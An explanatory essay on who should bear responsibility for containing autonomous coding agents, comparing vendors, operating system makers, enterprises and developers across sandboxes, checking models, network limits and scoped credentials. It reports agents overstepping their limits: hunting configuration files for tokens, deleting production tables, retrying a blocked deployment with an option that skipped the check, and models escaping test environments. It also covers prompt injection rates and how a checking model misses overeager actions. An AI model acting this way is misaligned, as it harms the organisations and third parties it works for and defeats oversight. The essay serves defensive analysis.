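# Who should bear responsibility for containing autonomous coding agents

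## What containing a coding agent involves and who could do it

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and can also run commands, edit files and call online services. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Earlier programming assistants only suggested text, which had no effect until a programmer accepted it, but an agent's mistake takes effect as soon as the command runs. Containment means limiting what an agent can reach or damage, whatever it tries to do.

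Four parties could contain a coding agent. The vendor is the company that supplies the agent, though sometimes one company makes the model and another makes the program around it. The operating system maker controls the software the agent runs on. The enterprise is the organisation whose staff and systems use the agent, and the individual developer is the person who starts it and gives it tasks.

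### From task to finished work

The harness is the program around the model. It gives the model tools, asks the user for permission and carries out the model's commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this cycle works in OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request along with standing instructions, a list of tools and details such as the current folder. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model returns a message without a tool request, which may come after hundreds of commands.

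A developer who types "fix the failing tests" does not choose any of the steps the agent takes in response. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again.

How much of a coding agent's work a person checks depends more on the settings than on the product. The same agent can work at level 3 or level 4 of the six levels of autonomy described in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026). At level 3, the agent runs commands while a person supervises and approves the risky ones. At level 4, the person looks only at the finished outcome, by which time a flaw may already have reached shared systems.

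An agent on a developer's own machine normally runs under that developer's user account, and the operating system grants access by account. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) points out that agents on personal laptops can also use secrets and login credentials. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) uses the term "effective authority" for everything an agent can cause through its combined tools, credentials and network access.

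Letting an agent inherit its user's access breaks an old rule of computer security, least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) contrasts authority that a user delegates to an agent with authority that an organisation issues to the agent's own identity, which can be much narrower. But inherited access needs no setup, and nobody knows at the start of a task exactly what access it will need. An agent may have to install a compiler or repair a dependency halfway through.

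### An invented example

In an invented case, a company sells booking software to medical clinics, and one of its developers tells a coding agent to repair a broken test environment. A login fails, so the agent searches the project folder and finds an access token (a string of characters that works like a password) in a configuration file. Somebody created the token long ago for another job, and it gives control over everything the company keeps with its cloud provider. The agent mistakes a damaged storage volume for part of the test environment and deletes it to rebuild it. The volume holds the production database, the live one that the clinics use. The deletion also removes the backups, because the token covers them too.

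The case could happen without an attacker or a software defect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake about what a resource is, prompt injection, and a model with goals of its own. The invented agent is overeager when it uses the token and mistaken when it deletes the volume. Anthropic's internal incident log includes real events that resemble parts of the case. In one, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. In another, which Anthropic attributes to overeagerness, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database.

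Salomon and colleagues, who work at a security company, report a similar case from real-world use. Three developers on one team had turned off approval of individual commands on machines whose credentials gave access to production databases. Two of the agents deleted production tables. Both tables were temporary, the developers meant to rebuild them, and nobody lost any data, but no control in place distinguished a temporary table from a vital one. Because the underlying records are confidential, the case shows that such a setup exists but not how common it is.

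In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides hostile instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, a file or a bug report. The model receives that material together with the user's request, so the hidden instructions can make the agent use any of its access for the attacker's purpose.

### The layers of containment

| Layer | What it stops | What it cannot stop | Who controls it |
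|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Many harmful actions before the agent attempts them | Well-meant mistakes about what the user wanted or what a resource is | Vendor (the model maker) |
| Permission prompts | Any action the user recognises as wrong | Actions the user approves without reading or understanding them | Vendor designs them; developer answers them; enterprise can require them |
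| A checking model | Commands that look destructive or go beyond the request | Commands it wrongly judges the user to have authorised | Vendor; enterprise can add rules or turn it off |
| Operating system sandbox | Commands that touch forbidden files or connections | Damage inside the permitted area, or through tools outside the sandbox | Operating system maker supplies the mechanism; vendor builds it in; developer or enterprise turns it on |
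| Containers and virtual machines | Damage to the rest of the computer | Misuse of any data or token inside | Developer or enterprise; vendor for sessions in its own cloud |
| Network limits | Contact with unapproved destinations | Harm done through an approved destination | Vendor sets the default; developer or enterprise sets the list |
| Scoped credentials | Anything beyond the credential's authority, even if every earlier layer fails | Misuse within that authority | Enterprise, or a developer working alone |
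| Backups | Permanent loss of data | Leaks and downtime; also loss, if the agent can delete the backups | Enterprise, or a developer working alone |

**Training.** Training changes what an agent attempts without limiting what it can reach, so strictly it is not containment. It does determine how often the agent tests the other layers. Training can work very well against attackers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation the company commissioned. Prompt injections succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against its latest models with no other safeguard, compared with 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. The evidence on agents' restraint is less encouraging. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases.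 The invented agent's failure is also one of restraint.

A **permission prompt** asks the user to approve one action before the agent takes it. It protects only if the user refuses harmful actions, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. Claude Code's manual mode relies on a prompt to enforce the boundary around the project folder, and Anthropic warns that a command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. In the invented case, the prompt would show a deletion command and the identifier of a storage volume, and the developer would have to know that the identifier belonged to production. In bypass mode, the agent would act without showing the developer a prompt.

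**A checking model.** In what Anthropic calls auto mode, a second AI model approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in this mode. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower review re-examines whatever the filter flags.

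In March 2026 Anthropic reported that the full system let through 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. The sample of 52 is small, but in the misses the checking model had usually identified the danger and then treated what Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence" as consent. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says risky actions may pass when the request is ambiguous or the system lacks knowledge of the user's systems. Both conditions are present in the invented case. However, a rule against searching for usable tokens might well have stopped the agent earlier.

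*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in six harnesses on legitimate tasks with malicious instructions planted in the surrounding material. When a second model reviewed permission requests, 29.2% of the attack effects occurred and the agents met 77.1% of the legitimate requirements. With automatic approval, 95.6% of the attack effects occurred, but the agents met 95.4% of the legitimate requirements, and people turn checks off to get that gain.

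**Operating system sandbox.** A sandbox is an environment that enforces limits on the agent from outside it. In this version, the operating system blocks forbidden operations, and Anthropic notes that the limits also apply to every program the agent's commands start. Enforcement doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the moment of action. The weakness is that the sandbox can leave some of the agent's tools unrestricted. Claude Code's sandbox restricts shell commands but, according to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, not the built-in file tools or the add-on servers that connect the agent to other services. Bolin describes a similar gap in Codex.

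Vendors also ship different protections. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven systems, found that Codex and Google's Gemini CLI both support sandboxing on macOS, Linux and Windows. Claude Code's sandbox was optional as of July 2026, and OpenCode had only permission rules. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 40 harnesses and confirmed 205 implementations of ten security mechanisms, 109 of which are off by default. Excluding automatic approval, for which off is the safe setting, 83 of the remaining 175 are off by default.

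A sandbox that leaves the network open would not have prevented the deletion of the clinics' database. The token was in the project folder, where the agent had good reason to read files, and the deletion happened on the cloud provider's machines.

**Containers and virtual machines** put the whole agent, including its add-ons, inside a boundary. A container shares the core of the host's operating system, while a virtual machine has its own. In *Coding Agents in KVM*, Nagashima (2026) gives agents full administrative rights inside a disposable virtual machine and assumes that an attacker may take over everything in it. The attacker still can't reach files elsewhere on the computer but can steal a token inside the virtual machine, and deleting the machine does not cancel a stolen token. If the developer in the invented case had copied the project folder into a virtual machine, the token would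 have been copied with it.

**Network limits.** According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access in Codex is off by default. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, cutting the network reduced attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, but the share of task requirements that the agents met fell by 24.5 percentage points, almost entirely because some of the work needed the network. The usual compromise is a list of permitted destinations. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* recommends starting with a short list and widening it for each project. In the invented case, the cloud provider would probably be on the list, since the test environment runs there too.

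**Scoped credentials.** A token valid only for the test environment could not have deleted the production database, whatever the agent concluded about the volume. Salomon and colleagues recommend read-only access to production by default, with temporary extra rights when a task needs them. Vendors do some of this in their own clouds. Anthropic keeps the customer's main GitHub credential outside the agent's machine and supplies a short-lived substitute, and OpenAI removes configured secrets before the agent starts work. Neither measure protects against a token forgotten in a project file. How narrowly a token can be scoped also depends on the options its issuer offers, and here the issuer is the cloud provider, which is not one of the four parties.

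**Backups.** Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but Anthropic says this cannot reverse changes to remote databases or deployments. Someone else has to arrange backups for those systems, under credentials the agent does not hold. The invented company lost its backups because the same token could be used to delete them.

An enterprise can make several of these layers mandatory for its developers. OpenAI (2026) reports that it manages its own staff's use of Codex through central settings that users cannot override, including a mandatory sandbox. Anthropic says that Claude Code can enforce only its built-in sandbox, so an employer that wants every session inside a container must block other installations with its own device management tools. A developer working alone has only the vendor's defaults and whatever they set up themselves.

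### Preventing, paying and blame

Responsibility can mean a duty to prevent harm, a duty to pay for it, or blame. The duty to prevent harm belongs with someone who can act beforehand. The duty to pay applies afterwards, and a contract or an insurance policy can move it to a party that could not have prevented the harm. Blame is a judgement about fault. In the invented case, the enterprise could have prevented the loss by narrowing the token's permissions, and the vendor might have prevented it with a stricter checking model. An insurer might pay, while most of the blame might fall on an engineer who left the token in the file and quit two years ago.

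People easily confuse these meanings. Anthropic's earlier security page, *How we approach security*, told users, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." This gives users the task of preventing harm, but it doesn't follow that a user who misses something should bear the loss, or that the vendor is free of fault. Auto mode has since moved most of the reviewing to a model, although Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

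It also matters who suffers the harm. An agent that wipes a developer's holiday photographs harms its user. The lost database harms the employer, which chose or at least allowed the agent and whose contract with the vendor can divide the loss. The clinics' patients are third parties who neither supplied the agent nor chose to use it, and may not know it exists. They cannot limit the token's permissions or negotiate the contract, so an arrangement that suits the vendor and the employer may still leave patients badly protected.

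When a vendor tests an agent in-house, it makes the model, runs the harness, owns the systems and employs the people who start the agent, so it holds every role except, usually, that of operating system maker. Zhu and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported failures of network isolation during their own cybersecurity evaluations. Anyone outside the company harmed by such a failure is a third party, and the vendor has no customer to share the duty of preventing it. An escape from a vendor's test is therefore good evidence about the vendor's own care, but not about how vendors and customers should divide the work. By contrast, when an agent deletes the wrong branch of a code repository during an Anthropic engineer's ordinary work, Anthropic is in much the same position as any other employer.

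## The case for making vendors responsible

The argument for making vendors responsible for containment begins with their control over a coding agent's default settings. The vendor decides whether a sandbox is on, whether the agent can reach the internet and what a user must do to enter bypass mode. Customers can change most of these settings, but first they have to learn that a setting exists and what might go wrong without it.

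A vendor can also learn from more failures than any one customer sees. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, which might have belonged to someone else. In another, a safety check stopped a deployment and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic designed auto mode to block actions like these, and it ships the same default rules, more than twenty of them, to every user. A company that learned from one of these failures on its own could protect only its own staff. The published evidence for this advantage is thin, though. Anthropic's log is internal, and the real sessions it used for testing came from its own employees, so neither source shows much about what Anthropic learns from customers.

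Vendors also profit from autonomy. They can charge more for an agent that works for an hour without stopping than for one that asks for approval every minute, because buyers value it more. If customers pay for accidents, vendors have less reason to spend money on preventing them. The profit argument is more about who should pay for harm than who should prevent it, since customers profit from autonomy too, and profiting from an agent does not by itself give anyone the power to stop its commands.

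### Secure by design

The argument is older than coding agents. In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and agencies from a dozen other countries applied it to software in general in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. The paper asks manufacturers to take ownership of their customers' security and to judge themselves by what happens to customers, not by their own effort. A product should be "secure by default", meaning that it resists common threats out of the box, at no extra charge.

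The agencies especially criticize hardening guides, which tell customers what settings to change to make a product safe. Some guides are hard to find. Others assume expertise that most customers lack, or come from engineers who don't know how attackers work. Millions of customers then repeat the same work, often with little time or money, when a few manufacturers could have done it once. "Relying on hardening guides simply doesn't scale," the agencies write. They also object when manufacturers explain a breach by pointing out that the customer had left a protection off. They want the manufacturer to say instead whether the protection would have prevented the breach, and to consider turning it on for everyone.

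CISA and its partners write that their secure-by-design principles apply to makers of AI systems and models. They define secure by design as protection against malicious actors, so the principles don't fully fit the invented case, in which an agent deleted the clinics' database without an attacker's involvement. But their reasoning about defaults applies reasonably well to accidents, because a customer who cannot judge whether a setting protects against attackers is no better at judging whether it protects against an agent that exceeds its instructions.

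The remedies apply less well to coding agents. Much of the guidance concerns defects that a manufacturer can permanently remove from its code, such as passing unchecked user input to a database. No one has a comparable fix for overeagerness. When Anthropic tried to correct its checking model's most common error by rewriting the instructions, it found no change that did more good than harm.

The guidance has no legal force, and the campaign behind it has weakened. CISA introduced a voluntary pledge for software companies in May 2024, and about 300 had signed by April 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). That month the two officials who led the campaign, Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, left the agency. CISA's acting director said the agency remained firmly committed to the principles, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Secure by Design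 Initiative Leaders Resign*. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, dismissed the campaign as toothless and promised to use the government's purchasing power instead, according to Biometric Update's *US cybersecurity at a crossroads as Trump admin rewrites federal cyber policy*.

In November 2026 the two former officials launched a nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute, to promote the idea outside government. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) argue that software makers should be responsible because they can best prevent harm. They accept that customers should install updates faster and follow hardening guides, but say that this leaves customers to bear the consequences of defects they did not create.

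CISA itself is still advising AI companies. In October 2026, after several companies' models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organisations, CISA, the NSA and a standards centre at the Department of Commerce published guidance on securing such tests. The guidance is voluntary, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). The agencies recommend technical controls and monitoring from outside the test environment, and they caution against relying solely on other AI systems to restrain a model. The guidance covers vendors' own testing, not customers' everyday use of coding agents, but the caution would also apply to a product that relies mainly on a second model to check the agent.

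### What vendors ship

For *Harness Engineering*, four researchers read the source code of eleven harnesses, about four million lines, mostly in versions from July 2026. They recorded how each harness decides which commands to run and what isolates those commands from the rest of the machine. They did not attack the harnesses or measure how often the protections work. Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's source, so they used a copy that became public in March 2026, and the current product may differ. One of the eleven, OpenClaw, is a personal assistant that hands programming work to other agents.

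| Isolation of the agent's commands | Harnesses | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox for macOS, Linux and Windows | Codex, Gemini CLI | Codex has the heavier investment |
| Built-in sandbox that the user must turn on | Claude Code | Uses a sandbox package that Anthropic also publishes separately |
| Containers or other outside environments | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes | Hermes has only rules when it runs directly on the user's machine |
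| None built in | Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Pi, Aider, OpenClaw | Mistral Vibe and OpenCode rely on permission rules; Pi offers isolation through optional extensions |

Codex includes its own copy of Bubblewrap, a Linux program that restricts a command's view of the computer's files and network. On macOS and Windows, Codex uses the operating system's own mechanisms. Some folders, including the one that holds the project's version history, stay read-only even inside the area where the agent may write. Gemini CLI covers the same three systems with a lighter design that uses programs already on the machine.

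The size of a harness does not explain these differences. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and OpenCode about 578,000, yet neither contains an operating system sandbox. The makers of Hermes focused instead on recognising dangerous material. Hermes blocks twelve command patterns, including one that erases the whole disk, even when the user has turned off approvals. OpenCode analyses the grammar of each command so that a user can approve one kind without approving all of them, but by default it allows most actions inside the project folder. The researchers conclude that building a sandbox is a choice that takes a lot of work, and that a harness does not gain one simply by growing larger.

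Leaving containment to vendors' goodwill gives customers very uneven protection. A developer who switches from Codex to OpenCode loses the operating system's protection, even though the computer, credentials and task stay the same. Zhu and colleagues also found that many of the protections harnesses do include are off by default, which widens the gap.

The two best-known coding agents differ in whether they sandbox commands by default. According to OpenAI, Codex runs local commands in an operating system sandbox by default, typically limited to the current workspace. To remove the sandbox, the user has to choose a profile with "danger" in its name, which OpenAI's *Permissions* reserves for cases where such broad access is intentional. Anthropic writes that Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, that users turn it on with a command or a setting, and that it does not support native Windows.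 According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, if the sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it unless the user has changed that behaviour.

Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability must be configured and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. At the time, Claude Code asked users for approval by default. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode, as Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, so their main default protection is a second model's judgement. Whether this counts as secure by default is arguable. The customer gets some protection without configuring anything, as CISA and its partners ask, but the second model can wrongly allow a command that a sandbox would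 have blocked. OpenAI's choice shows that a vendor can sell a coding agent with the sandbox on by default.

A duty on vendors would also require a way to check whether they meet it, and reading the source code is becoming less useful for that. Google ended Gemini CLI's service for consumers in June 2026 and replaced it with Antigravity CLI, whose source it does not publish. Customers of a closed product have to trust the vendor's description of its protections or pay someone to test them.

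### What a vendor cannot see

In the invented case, the deletion command did not show that the storage volume held a production database, and the vendor had no other way of knowing. The vendor also could not have known how much the forgotten token controlled. If the duty belongs to whoever has the relevant knowledge, this looks like a strong reason to give it to the customer.

Anthropic's design reflects the problem. The instructions for auto mode's checking model have a fixed part and slots where customers can describe their own systems, the actions they want blocked and any exceptions. If a customer fills in nothing, the checking model trusts only the code repository in which the user is working. Anthropic also deliberately withholds the output of the agent's commands from the checking model, because an attacker could hide instructions there. So when the agent names a job that the user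 never mentioned, the checking model cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation, and it found that the checking model was worse at catching overeager actions when shown more of the session.

A vendor can still decide what the agent should do when nobody knows what a resource is. It could have the agent treat every database as production until the customer says otherwise, and refuse any credential that the customer did not supply for the task. Auto mode's default rules do some of this by covering production deployments, changes to shared resources that the agent did not create, and searches of credential stores for usable tokens.

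A more cautious filter interrupts more ordinary work. Used alone, Anthropic's fast filter missed 6.6% of overeager actions, well under half the full system's rate, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, about twenty times the full system's rate. Anthropic chose fewer interruptions, but a vendor legally required to contain its agent might accept more of them to catch more overeager actions. It could do so without learning more about its customers' systems.

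A vendor can also recognise some credentials by the name of the variable or the type of file that holds them. Before each command, Gemini CLI removes environment variables (values that a program passes to the programs it starts) if their names contain words such as "TOKEN" or "SECRET". OpenCode asks the user before it reads the type of file where programmers usually keep passwords. Neither measure would catch a token in a file with an ordinary name.

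For everything else, the vendor can build controls and leave customers to set them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes this approach, with settings that let a security team decide what agents can access and when they need human approval. This is reasonable for a company with a security team, but it leaves a developer working alone to secure the agent themselves, just as a hardening guide does.

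### Separate makers of model and harness

Placing a duty on "the vendor" assumes there is only one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral each make both a model and a harness, but most of the other harnesses in *Harness Engineering* work with models from many companies. Pi can connect to 35 model providers. Omnigent, which Databricks released in June 2026, runs other companies' harnesses, including Pi. One session could therefore involve the model's supplier, Pi's maker and Databricks. If the agent deletes a database, each can argue that another should have stopped it.

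The natural reply is to give each company the duty that matches what it controls. The harness maker's program runs the commands, so that company can restrict files, network access and credentials whatever commands the model outputs. The model maker receives and returns text, and cannot reliably tell whether the commands run in a sandbox. It can train the model to show restraint and resist hidden instructions, and it can tell harness makers how often that training fails. On this division, containment in the strict sense is the harness maker's job, and the model maker is more like a company that supplies brakes to a car manufacturer.

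Gaps can still open between the layers. When Hermes runs commands in a container, it skips its checks for dangerous commands unless the user has connected the container to folders on the host machine. This makes sense if only the host needs protecting, but a container doesn't protect a remote database. Databricks instead built a sandbox into Omnigent, even though some of the harnesses Omnigent runs already have one. Vendors also disagree about which reported sandbox weaknesses they are responsible for fixing.

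### Open-source harnesses and open-weight models

Some harnesses have no company behind them. Aider, one of the earliest coding agents, had its last stable release in February 2026, and volunteers now maintain it. It has no sandbox, and if a law required one, it would be unclear who had to comply. Anyone may also copy an open-source harness and delete its safeguards. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, pose a similar problem because the maker cannot retrain or recall copies already downloaded.

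But open source is a poor sign that a vendor lacks resources. OpenAI develops Codex in the open, and Codex has the heaviest isolation of the eleven harnesses. OpenCode and Hermes are among the most popular harnesses on GitHub, and the organisations behind them have chosen to spend their effort on things other than isolation. The objection applies to small or absent vendors, whether or not they publish their code.

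Small vendors can borrow much of what they need to contain their agents. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* invites people who build their own agents to use the company's published sandbox code, and Pi's users can already add it as an extension. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research project whose core is about 100 lines long, can run its commands in several kinds of container or in Bubblewrap. CISA and its partners acknowledge that smaller manufacturers may struggle to follow their recommendations, and they want the industry to make the necessary tools widely available. Sandboxing tools largely are, so a small vendor can now offer isolation without writing thousands of lines of its own code.

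Pi's documentation contains a more principled objection, that a partial sandbox inside the harness "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". This worry is reasonable, since a user could easily assume, wrongly, that Claude Code's sandbox also covers its built-in file tools. But Pi's own tools run with all of the user's permissions unless the user installs something to restrict them. The risk of misunderstanding is a better reason to isolate the whole agent, or to state plainly what a sandbox leaves out, than to ship no sandbox.

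The harness can restrict an agent no matter who trained its model, so open weights do not by themselves prevent containment. Several companies that release open-weight models, including Alibaba and Moonshot AI, also supply a harness, so they could take on the harness maker's duty as well. The hard case is a downloaded model in a harness that nobody maintains, where only the person or company that chose the combination can contain the agent.

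## The case for operating system makers

Every coding agent, even a downloaded model in a harness that nobody maintains, has to run on an operating system. Every file an agent opens and every connection it makes goes through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can block it. Microsoft, Apple and the organisations behind Linux could therefore limit every coding agent on a computer, including agents whose vendors ship no sandbox.

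The technical argument is that a harness cannot reliably control the programs it starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that a harness can inspect a command before running it, but cannot see what any program started by that command does. For example, an agent might write a script and then run it through a test tool that the user has already approved. Limits in the operating system apply to every program inside the sandbox, however it started. Microsoft's October 2026 announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, states the principle that "an agent cannot be its own security authority."

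This supports enforcement by the operating system, which Codex and Claude Code already use for their own sandboxes. The stronger claim is that the operating system's maker should supply one ready-made sandbox so that vendors don't each have to build their own. One reason is that a boundary around the whole agent would include its add-on servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain moments), which, as NVIDIA notes, often start outside a vendor's own sandbox.

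Sandboxes are also easy to get wrong. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a program that runs several companies' agents inside a common boundary on macOS and Linux. In an early Linux version, a private temporary folder accidentally hid the agents' workspaces, so tests of file tampering and credential theft passed without testing anything. Any vendor that builds its own sandbox can make a similar mistake. A mistake in a shared mechanism would expose more people, but one update could fix it for all of them.

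### Phone apps

Phone operating systems already limit what each app can access, and the app's developer cannot switch those limits off. Android gives each app its own user account in the underlying Linux system, so one app normally cannot open another's private files. iOS runs every App Store app in a sandbox. To use the camera or the user's location, an app has to request access from the operating system, which shows the permission prompt and enforces the user's answer.

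Desktop programs normally run with the access of the user's account. Apple requires sandboxing for apps in its Mac App Store, but developers usually install coding agents from elsewhere.

The comparison with phones is imperfect. A phone app rarely needs another app's files, whereas a coding agent needs the developer's compiler, test suite and version history. A phone can also distinguish one app's activity from another's, but on a desktop, a command from the agent looks the same as one the developer typed because both run under the same account.

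### How the existing mechanisms restrict a process

A process is a running program. Each mechanism attaches limits to a process at or near its start.

The macOS kernel's sandbox is called Seatbelt. The harness writes a list of rules and starts the agent's command through a program called sandbox-exec, which passes the rules to the kernel. When the command tries to open a file or a connection, the kernel checks the rules and returns an error if they forbid it. Zhao's rules, for example, forbid all writing except in the agent's workspace and a few other folders. They block reading from common credential stores and allow network connections only to a local proxy that filters the traffic. They also block the messages that let one Mac program control another, since an agent could otherwise get an unrestricted program to do what the rules forbid.

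Linux offers two approaches, Landlock and namespaces. With Landlock, a program restricts itself by listing the kinds of access to limit, naming the folders that remain open, and having the kernel apply the rules. After that, neither the program nor anything it starts can regain the lost access. Namespaces give a process its own view of the computer, which might contain an empty home folder and no network connection. Bubblewrap is a small program that sets up namespaces and runs a command inside them. Zhao's version makes the whole disk read-only, covers every home folder with an empty one, and puts back only the compilers and the agent's own folders.

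On Windows, every process carries an access token, which records its user's identity and privileges. A program can make a restricted copy of the token with fewer privileges and a second list of identities. A process that uses this copy gets access only if both the normal list and the second list would allow it. AppContainer, a newer mechanism, gives a process its own identity and denies it most files and all network access unless someone has granted them to that identity.

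| Mechanism | Standing | Main weakness for coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt, through sandbox-exec | Apple calls the tool a legacy interface and publishes no full guide to its rule language | Development tools read files all over the disk, so rules usually list what to block and can miss a secret |
| Landlock | Documented, and part of the Linux kernel since 2021 | Cannot filter connections by website name |
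| Namespaces, through Bubblewrap | Documented and actively maintained | Some distributions restrict namespaces by default |
| Windows restricted tokens | Documented and long established | Do not limit the network by themselves |
| Windows AppContainer | Documented, but Microsoft introduced it for store apps | Many development tools expect wider access |

Apple's position is the weakest of the three. The Mac sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex depend on a tool that Apple discourages people from using. According to Zhao, vendors keep using it because Apple's alternatives require either special privileges or waiting for a full virtual machine to start.

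NVIDIA points out that Seatbelt, AppContainer and Bubblewrap all leave sandboxed code running on the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let the code out. NVIDIA therefore recommends virtual machines, which have separate kernels. The risk grows as models get better at finding security flaws, and Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) acknowledges research in which language models are learning to escape sandboxes.

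### What the makers have shipped

Microsoft has added containment for agents to Windows in stages. In late 2025 it previewed agent connectors, which send an agent's requests to other programs through a proxy that handles consent and keeps records. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes another preview, which gives each agent a separate Windows session with its own permissions.

The main product is Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), announced in June 2026. A developer lists the files and network destinations that an agent needs, and Windows enforces the list. Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents because it is light enough not to slow the developer down, and GitHub's Copilot CLI adopted it early. Session isolation is heavier and runs the agent under a separate user account, away from the developer's desktop, clipboard and keyboard. Windows records the agent's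 actions under that account, which helps distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's.

*Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported that MXC became generally available on Windows 11 in October 2026. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that Microsoft would "soon" let companies manage MXC through Intune, its service for controlling employees' devices. In June, Microsoft still listed small virtual machines for riskier work as a future feature.

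*Microsoft Execution Containers* illustrates the product with an agent updating a website. The agent can edit the site's code and read the production server's configuration, but Windows stops it from changing that configuration, even if the model picks that as the quickest solution. Microsoft leaves it to the agent's developer, or the organisation using the agent, to write the policy that sets these limits.

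Unlike phone isolation, MXC therefore requires an agent's maker to adopt it. The Intune policies that Millward describes also apply to agents that have integrated MXC. A harness whose maker ignores MXC runs on Windows much as it did before. In June Microsoft reported that OpenClaw's main components already ran inside MXC on Windows, and that Hermes, which relies only on rules when it runs directly on the user's machine, would use MXC in a new Windows application.

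On macOS and Linux, agent vendors still build sandboxes from the operating system's general-purpose mechanisms. In 2025 Apple released an open-source tool that runs each Linux container on a Mac in its own small virtual machine. An agent could work inside such a container but could not build iPhone or Mac apps there, because Apple's development tools run only on macOS.

### One boundary for agents from different companies

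Aegis OS runs on top of macOS or Linux and uses their sandboxes, so it is not an operating system in the ordinary sense. When an agent starts a task, Aegis OS gives it a copy of the project. The copy shares disk space with the original until the agent changes a file, so copying 1,000 files on a Mac takes about 6 milliseconds. The agent edits files and runs tests inside the copy without permission prompts. When the agent finishes, Aegis OS checks for conflicts with the real project and prompts a person to approve the changes. The person can also grant a lease, which approves further changes for a set time.

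Zhao took records of 52 real coding sessions, containing 28,087 tool calls, and worked out how many prompts each arrangement would have produced.

| Arrangement | Prompts | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every change | 14,974 | 53.3% |
| Allow edits in the project and a list of familiar commands | 8,016 | 28.5% |
| Copy of the project and a sandbox, with approval of the finished changes | 1,397 | 5.0% |
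| Aegis OS with leases | 315 | 1.1% |

Compared with asking before every change, the copy and sandbox remove 90.7% of prompts, and adding leases raises the reduction to 97.9%. But few developers work with a prompt before every change. Compared with the list of familiar commands, the reductions are still about 83% and 96%. Such lists have limited benefit because 39% of the shell commands joined several commands or ran an inline script, which can't be safely approved with a simple list.

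The sessions came from a single engineering organisation, and most of the figures are calculated from records. But in five further sessions, agents actually worked under Aegis OS, which produced 35 prompts in 2,040 tool calls. Fewer prompts don't mean proportionately less reviewing, since one approval may cover an entire task's changes. Zhao's estimate of the time saved assumes five seconds per prompt, which is hardly enough time to read one.

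Zhao also ran 80 attacks, ten in each of eight categories, and Aegis OS blocked all of them on both macOS and Linux. An imitation of the sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code let 68 succeed with the network on and 48 with it off. The comparison favors Aegis OS because Zhao wrote each category to test one of its components. Twenty of the attacks involve agents making conflicting edits, which ordinary sandboxes aren't designed to prevent. One attack reads a secret from a folder called "custom_vault", meant to represent an unanticipated location, but the macOS rules block that folder by name. The Linux version hides the entire home folder, so its result is more convincing.

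Another experiment is more useful for deciding who should contain agents. Zhao turned off one component at a time and repeated the attacks. Without the operating system's sandbox, 30 of the 80 attacks succeeded. These were all the attempts to write outside the workspace, steal credentials or make forbidden connections. Aegis OS's own checks still blocked the other 50. These checks use information specific to agents' work, such as which build scripts run automatically and which requests a token may be sent with. An operating system maker would have to build something similar to get the same protection. But Zhao's protection works only if the user turns off or redirects each agent's built-in tools, while an operating system maker could enforce limits without the agent vendor's cooperation.

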